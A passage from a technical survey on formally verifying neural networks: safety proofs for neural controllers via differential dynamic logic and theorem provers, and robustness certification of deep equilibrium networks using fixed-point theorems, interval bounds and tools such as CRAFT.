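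| 1,024 | over the limit | 1.94 s | 38 | preserved |

A second set of tests, in which the environment varies the size of each movement unpredictably, gave similar times. The method therefore scales well to large networks, but the state in these tests had only two dimensions. Halving a box along every dimension produces 4 pieces in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. The whole check also ran on a general-purpose solver, which is not designed for large networks, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of splitting the check. Zhou and Tripakis tried to use specialised verifiers for the whole check, but these could not express the environment's part.

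### Reusing a safety proof from control theory

In the last two methods, a person or a program has to find regions or an invariant for the particular system. Control engineers have already proved which actions are safe for many physical systems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses such proofs with a method called VerSAILLE.

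The starting point is a control envelope, which defines the set of actions a controller may take in each state. For a car following another, the envelope always allows full braking but allows other accelerations only under certain conditions. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical processes, shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The proof also supplies an invariant.

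The network then has to satisfy a single contract, which requires it to choose an action that the envelope allows in every state within the invariant. If a verifier proves this, the safety guarantee carries over to the network. The guarantee has no time limit and covers continuous motion between decisions. The rule is again a chain, because the existing proof deals with the feedback.

The contract usually contains products of variables, such as squared speeds, which ordinary network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace these products with linear approximations, run an ordinary verifier, and use an exact solver to check whether any counterexample is real.

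Their largest test concerned networks that advise pilots to climb or descend so as to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and which one is in use depends on the previous advice. They checked eight networks for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level:

- The networks for the previous advice "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. Each proof took about 20 minutes.
- The other six were unsafe. The tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each, in 3.7 to 5.5 hours.

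In one counterexample, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The two positive results are limited too. They leave out the output "clear of conflict", and both networks had counterexamples when the other aircraft was not flying level.

### A complete proof in a theorem prover

VerSAILLE's users still have to combine the logical proof and the verifier's result by hand. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a language called Vehicle. The user writes the network's contract once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for a network verifier and a statement for a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The theorem prover then shows that the system is safe with any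 function that satisfies the contract, so the proof doesn't involve the network's weights.

Their main example is a car on a straight road with a crosswind. Its state consists of the wind speed w, the position p, the sideways velocity v and the sensor reading s:

w_t = w_(t-1) + δ_t
p_t = p_(t-1) + v_(t-1) + w_t
s_t = p_t + e_t
v_t = v_(t-1) + N(s_t, s_(t-1))

The wind changes by at most 1 per step, so |δ_t| ≤ 1, and the sensor error satisfies |e_t| ≤ 0.25. The network N receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in velocity. Its contract is:

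if |s_t| ≤ 3.25 and |s_(t-1)| ≤ 3.25, then |N(s_t, s_(t-1)) + 2 s_t − s_(t-1)| < 1.25

So the network has to compute roughly s_(t-1) − 2 s_t, with an error ε_t smaller than 1.25. If we substitute this into the equations, the old position, the velocity and the wind speed cancel out:

p_(t+1) = δ_(t+1) − 2 e_t + e_(t-1) + ε_t

The absolute value of the right-hand side is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, so the car stays less than 3 units from the centre of the road. The next reading is therefore below 3.25, and the network's assumption holds again. If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, it stays within these limits forever.

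This proof comes closest to the circular rule among the proofs for neural controllers discussed here. The network's contract assumes that readings are small, and the rest of the system guarantees this as long as the network has satisfied its contract at earlier steps. The one-step delay makes the argument sound. Daggitt and colleagues don't use a separate circular rule, because the theorem prover can carry out the induction directly.

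They proved the car safe in the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In Rocq, they also verified a medical device with continuous dynamics, which they believe is the first result of this kind in a general-purpose theorem prover. The car example is very small, with a network of two inputs and one output. Finding the contract also took human insight, since someone had to see that s_(t-1) − 2 s_t would make the other terms cancel.

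### Circular proofs inside a network

None of these five methods splits a single network's computation graph into parts that depend on each other. The controllers compute each action from their current inputs, and any memory, such as the car's previous sensor reading, is stored outside the network. RnnVerify comes closer because its bounds depend on each other, although Jacoby and colleagues present them as an invariant.

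A recurrent controller would also need an internal invariant, like the counter in Ishii's example. Suppose the car's network had a memory neuron with m_t = 0.5 m_(t-1) + s_t, starting at 0. Readings s_t between -3.25 and 3.25 would keep m_t between -6.5 and 6.5, and a verifier would need this bound to prove the network's contract.

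## Cycles without a time delay: equilibrium networks

Every circular proof so far relied on a delay somewhere in the loop. When two components affect each other instantaneously, equally plausible contracts can lead to a false conclusion.

### What the delay contributes

Take two neurons that read each other's current values:

a = max(0, b)
b = max(0, a)

Suppose we want to prove that a and b are both at most 1. The contract "if b ≤ 1, then a ≤ 1" is true, and so is "if a ≤ 1, then b ≤ 1". But any pair of equal non-negative numbers solves both equations, including a = b = 5. The contracts can't exclude this solution because it violates both assumptions as well as both guarantees.

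Now give each connection a delay of one timestep and start both neurons at 0:

a_(t+1) = max(0, b_t)
b_(t+1) = max(0, a_t)

The circular rule for delayed cycles now proves the bound from the same two contracts. The delayed system could still stay at a = b = 5 forever, but a run that starts at 0 never reaches those values.

With a time delay, the proof can start from a step where the bounds hold, and any later failure requires an earlier one. Without the delay, the two failures can occur together, each making the other possible.

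### A fixed-point theorem in place of induction

We can write the equations of an instantaneous cycle as z = f(z), where z is the vector of all values in the loop. A solution is a fixed point of f, or equilibrium. Together, the two contracts mean that f maps the set K into itself, where K is the square with a and b between 0 and 1. The lower bound is 0 because neither neuron's output can be negative.

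By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one solution lies in K if f is continuous and K is non-empty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex (without dents or holes). For example, if z is a single number and f maps the interval [0, 1] into itself, then f(z) − z is at least 0 at z = 0 and at most 0 at z = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere in the interval.

The theorem doesn't rule out other solutions outside K, such as a = b = 5. If we also show that the equations have only one solution, that solution must lie in K, so the bounds hold. This argument replaces the induction over time.

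K also has to be bounded. The function max(0, h + 1) maps the unbounded set h ≥ 0 into itself, but h = max(0, h + 1) has no solution. The rotating state from earlier sections shows why K has to be convex. If (p, q) starts on the circle of radius 1, it stays there, so p² + q² = 1 is an inductive invariant of the delayed system. Without the delay, the only solution of the equations is p = q = 0, which is not on the circle. An inductive invariant can therefore be false for the instantaneous version of a system, even if that version has a unique solution.

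### Uniqueness from contraction

One way to prove uniqueness is to show that f is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two points closer together by at least a fixed factor ρ below 1:

‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ ρ ‖z − z′‖

If z and z′ are both solutions, then f(z) = z and f(z′) = z′, so the left-hand side equals ‖z − z′‖. The distance between z and z′ is then at most ρ times itself, so it must be 0.

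A contraction also has at least one solution. If we apply f repeatedly from any starting point, each move is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the points approach a limit, and this limit is a solution. This result is Banach's fixed-point theorem.

The two modules used to introduce the circular rule become a contraction with ρ = 0.5 when we remove their delays:

a = max(0, 0.5 b + x)
b = max(0, 0.5 a)

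For inputs x in [0, 1], the contracts a ≤ 4/3 and b ≤ 2/3 are valid again, and at x = 1 the solution has a and b equal to their bounds. The opening example has gains of 1 instead of 0.5, so it narrowly fails the small-gain condition.

### Equilibrium networks

Some networks contain such equations by design. Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models in 2019. Such a model has a layer f that receives both the network's input x and its own output, and the model uses a value z that the layer leaves unchanged:

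z = f(z, x)

This is like applying the same layer infinitely many times, but a numerical solver can search for z directly. Winston and Kolter (2020) explain in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* that these models need much less memory during training because they don't store intermediate layers. However, the equation may have no solution or several solutions, and solvers often converge only after careful tuning.

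Winston and Kolter therefore developed the monotone operator equilibrium network, or monDEQ. Its equation is

z = σ(W z + U x + b)

and its weights must satisfy the following condition for some m > 0 and every vector v:

vᵀ W v ≤ (1 − m) ‖v‖²

For a single neuron, this means that its weight on itself is at most 1 − m. A contraction would need a weight between −1 and 1, but the monotonicity condition also allows large negative weights. For example, the neuron

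z = max(0, −4z + x)

has exactly one solution for every x, which is x/5 when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

We can prove uniqueness for ReLU networks in a few lines. Suppose z and z′ are solutions for the same input, and let d = z − z′. The sums that enter the ReLUs then differ by W d. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so d_i² ≤ d_i (W d)_i for each neuron i. Adding these inequalities for all neurons gives

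‖d‖² ≤ dᵀ W d ≤ (1 − m) ‖d‖²

Since m is positive, d must be 0.

The condition takes the signs of the weights into account, unlike gains. The 45-degree rotation fails the small-gain condition but satisfies this one with m ≈ 0.29.

Finding the solution can still require a suitable solver. If we start the neuron above at 0 with x = 1 and apply its equation repeatedly, it jumps between 0 and 1 forever. A damped solver goes only a fraction α of the way at each iteration:

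z ← max(0, (1 − α) z + α (−4z + x))

With α = 0.1, this gives 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching the solution 0.2. Winston and Kolter note that damping always works for a monDEQ if α is small enough. They also use Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for every positive α and typically needs fewer iterations, but requires inverting a matrix.

Ordinary training often pushes W outside the permitted range. Winston and Kolter prevent this by writing it as

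W = (1 − m) I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and training A and B instead. The term AᵀA can only lower vᵀ W v, and B − Bᵀ doesn't affect it, so the condition holds for any A and B. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, use a weighted measure of length, which allows a larger class of networks.

### Interval bounds on the equilibrium

A robustness query allows each input to vary within an interval, so a verifier has to bound the equilibrium for all these inputs. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, treat the lower and upper bounds as unknowns in an equilibrium equation of their own. For the neuron z = max(0, −4z + x) with x between 1 and 1.5, the equations for the lower bound l and the upper bound u are

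l = max(0, −4u + 1)
u = max(0, −4l + 1.5)

One solution is l = 0 and u = 1.5. These bounds are valid but very loose, since the equilibrium lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Another solution is l = 1 and u = 0, which is not an interval because l is greater than u. So the interval equations can have more than one solution even if the network has only one equilibrium. Wei and Kolter solve this problem by restricting the weights so that the interval equations also have exactly one solution.

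Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, present an equilibrium network that can be certified on larger images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they report a certified error of 64.72% for pixel changes of up to 8/255, which means they could prove the network's answer correct and robust for 35.28% of the test images. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, they could do so for 5.55%.

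Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, found a way to tighten the intervals. In the equations above, the neuron's lower bound depends on its own upper bound, as if z could have two values at once. Jafarpour and colleagues use the same bound on both sides when a neuron feeds itself:

l = max(0, −4l + 1)
u = max(0, −4u + 1.5)

The solution is l = 0.2 and u = 0.3, which is exact. Negative connections between different neurons still combine opposite bounds, so the result is usually an over-approximation in larger networks.

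The method requires that each neuron's weight on itself, plus the absolute values of its weights from the other neurons, is below 1, possibly after rescaling the neurons. Under this condition, the damped iteration is a contraction for both the network and the bounds, so each has exactly one solution, and the bounds contain the network's equilibrium. Computing the bounds takes about as long as running the network twice.

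In a test with 100 neurons and 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, these bounds took 9.1 seconds. Plain intervals took 218 seconds and certified no images at any tested perturbation size. Bounding the differences between the labels' scores, instead of each score separately, took 11.3 seconds and certified more images. Even so, the share of images certified remained well below the share that withstood attacks.

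### Constraints that cover every solution

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, express the equilibrium equation through polynomials. The statement y = ReLU(x) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y (y − x) = 0

These constraints, applied to every neuron, describe all pairs of an input and an equilibrium. The verification problem is then to find how far a wrong label's score can rise above the correct label's. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, Chen and colleagues relax it to a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. The network is robust if the resulting upper bound is negative for every wrong label.

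A loop needs no special treatment here, because the solver does not compute the neurons in any order. The proof is also sound when there are several solutions, because all of them satisfy the constraints. In the opening example, the constraints allow a = b = 5, so the method could not prove that both neurons are at most 1. The MILP encoding of a ReLU has the same advantage, but it needs valid bounds on every neuron in advance, and in an instantaneous cycle finding those bounds is part of the verification problem.

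The main drawback is size. The semidefinite solver limited Chen and colleagues to networks with at most 87 neurons in the equilibrium layer.

### Following the solver with sets

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) uses the solver's iterations in place of time steps. The paper's tool, CRAFT, applies each iteration to a set of values and stops when the new set lies inside the previous one. The new set then contains the equilibrium for every allowed input.

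The proof is another induction. Once an iteration maps a closed set into itself, all later iterations stay inside it. The solver converges to the unique equilibrium, and a closed set contains the limit of any convergent sequence within it, so the equilibrium is in the set too.

For the neuron z = max(0, −4z + x) with x between 1 and 1.5, the damped iteration with α = 0.1 is z ← 0.5z + 0.1x for non-negative z. It maps the interval [0.1, 0.4] to [0.15, 0.35]. Since the new interval lies inside the old one, all the equilibria are in [0.15, 0.35]. Another iteration narrows this to [0.175, 0.325], which still contains every equilibrium because the iteration maps each one to itself. Further iterations approach the exact range [0.2, 0.3].

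The starting set matters. If we start from the single point 0.2, the intervals are [0.2, 0.25], [0.2, 0.275] and so on, and none lies inside the previous one. CRAFT also starts from a single equilibrium, but it enlarges its sets until the iteration maps one into itself. In one test without this enlargement, it found such a set for only 50 of 100 images and certified 9 instead of 30.

Boxes alone certified nothing in the same test. CRAFT therefore uses a zonotope with an added box, and regularly reduces the number of error terms so that it can quickly check whether one set lies inside another. These are the results for the first 100 test images of each dataset:

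| Dataset and network | Neurons in the equilibrium layer | Largest pixel change | Correct | Withstood attack | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 0.05 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 s |
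| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 s |

The convolutional networks were easier to certify despite their size, which surprised Müller and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, CRAFT certified 29 of the 32 images that withstood the attack, leaving at most three more to certify.

They also compared CRAFT with the most precise method of Chen and colleagues. These are the results for the network with 87 neurons:

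| Largest pixel change | Withstood attack | Certified, semidefinite | Certified, CRAFT | Time, semidefinite | Time, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 1,388 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 1,187 s | 2.7 s |
| 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 30 | 600 s | 15.8 s |
| 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 5 | 388 s | 14.5 s |

The paper describes CRAFT as about two orders of magnitude faster for changes of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07. But in its table, the speedup for these sizes ranges from 6 to about 450 times across the two networks compared.

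CRAFT can also cover a whole input space by splitting it into small regions. It certified the advice of a 100-neuron aircraft collision avoidance network on 82.8% of the relevant inputs.

### A solver that stops early

CRAFT's certificates apply to the exact equilibrium, but a real solver stops after finitely many iterations, usually when the last change is small. Every convergent solver can get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, so Müller and colleagues consider their certificates stronger than ones for a particular solver. But a deployed solver may stop too soon, and an input near a decision boundary could then get a different label than it would at the exact equilibrium.

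If the iteration is a contraction with factor ρ, we can bound the error:

distance to the equilibrium ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ) × length of the last move

With ρ = 0.5, the error is at most as large as the last move. With ρ = 0.99, it can be 99 times as large, so a solver that stops after a move of 0.001 may still be almost 0.1 from the equilibrium. To cover the solver's actual output, a verifier can enlarge the certified set by the largest possible error and check the property again.

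Müller and colleagues do this for a small program that computes square roots by repeated approximation. For inputs from 16 to 20, the exact roots lie between 4 and about 4.472. CRAFT proves that they lie between 3.983 and 4.493, and that the program's output lies between 3.982 and 4.495. The correction is tiny because the program's stopping rule is strict. Müller and colleagues did not apply this correction to their neural networks.

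If the solver always runs for a fixed number of iterations, we can also verify it as a recurrent network that receives the same input at every timestep. Unrolling this network gives a proof about the actual output and doesn't require the solver to converge or the equilibrium to be unique, although the unrolled network may be very large.

Deployment can also change the equilibrium, for instance if the weights are rounded to save memory. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) concerns this case. If rounding adds a matrix E to W and the norm of E is below the margin m, the rounded network still satisfies the monotonicity condition and has a unique equilibrium. But the equilibrium may have changed, so a certificate for the original weights may not hold for the rounded ones.

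Randomized smoothing, a statistical method, avoids the question of solver accuracy. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label the network gives most often. The standard form uses only the network's outputs, so the solver doesn't have to find exact equilibria. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) adapts this method to equilibrium networks. Its guarantees hold only with high probability, and they apply to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network. Müller and colleagues add that smoothing is especially slow for equilibrium networks because each run of the network needs a solver.

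### Networks with several equilibria

General deep equilibrium models don't have to satisfy the monotonicity condition. Consider

z = tanh(2z + x)

For x = 0, the solutions are 0 and about ±0.96. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the right-hand side maps the interval [0.5, 1] into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution in that interval. But another solution always exists close to −1, and the theorem doesn't establish which one the solver will return.

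One option is to prove the property for every solution, which the constraints of Chen and colleagues make possible for ReLU networks. This can be too strict if the solver never reaches some of the solutions.

The other option is to include the solver and its starting point in the query. If the solver applies the equation repeatedly from a point in [0.5, 1], every iterate stays in that interval, including the output. If it starts at 0 with x = −0.1, it ends up close to −1. The solver's iterations act as timesteps, so ordinary induction works again.

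*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) takes a related approach to smooth networks, including those with tanh. The method starts from a known equilibrium and follows it as the input changes gradually. Numerical checks must confirm that it stays on the same branch of solutions, and the method returns either a certified success or "inconclusive".

The example shows why such checks are necessary. As x falls from 0 to about −0.53, the upper solution falls from 0.96 to 0.71, where it meets the middle solution. For lower x, both disappear and only the solution close to −1 remains, so a tiny change in the input can make the output jump. Mathematicians call such a point a fold. Borisevich's method can continue through simple folds by following the curve of solutions as it turns back.

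### Networks that iterate until they are stable

Graph neural networks store values at the nodes of a graph and update each node from its neighbours. Some also repeat their layers until the result is stable. In *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits*, Barlag, Holzapfel and colleagues (2026) study versions in which a halting function determines after each round whether to stop. They prove that these networks can compute the same functions as circuits whose feedback passes through memory gates, which store values for the next round. The paper does not address verification, but the memory gates show that these loops contain a delay.

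For example, suppose every node repeatedly replaces its number with the largest among its own and its neighbours' numbers. In a connected graph, all nodes end up with the largest starting value. The final equations alone allow any common value, including 5, as in the opening example. But if every node starts at 1 or below, induction over the rounds proves that no node ever exceeds 1.

The same distinction applies to looped transformers, which pass their data through the same block of layers several times. If the number of passes is fixed, a verifier can unroll them. If the model stops once its values are stable, an invariant can cover every possible number of passes. An equilibrium argument would also need to show that the equilibrium is unique and to bound the stopping error.
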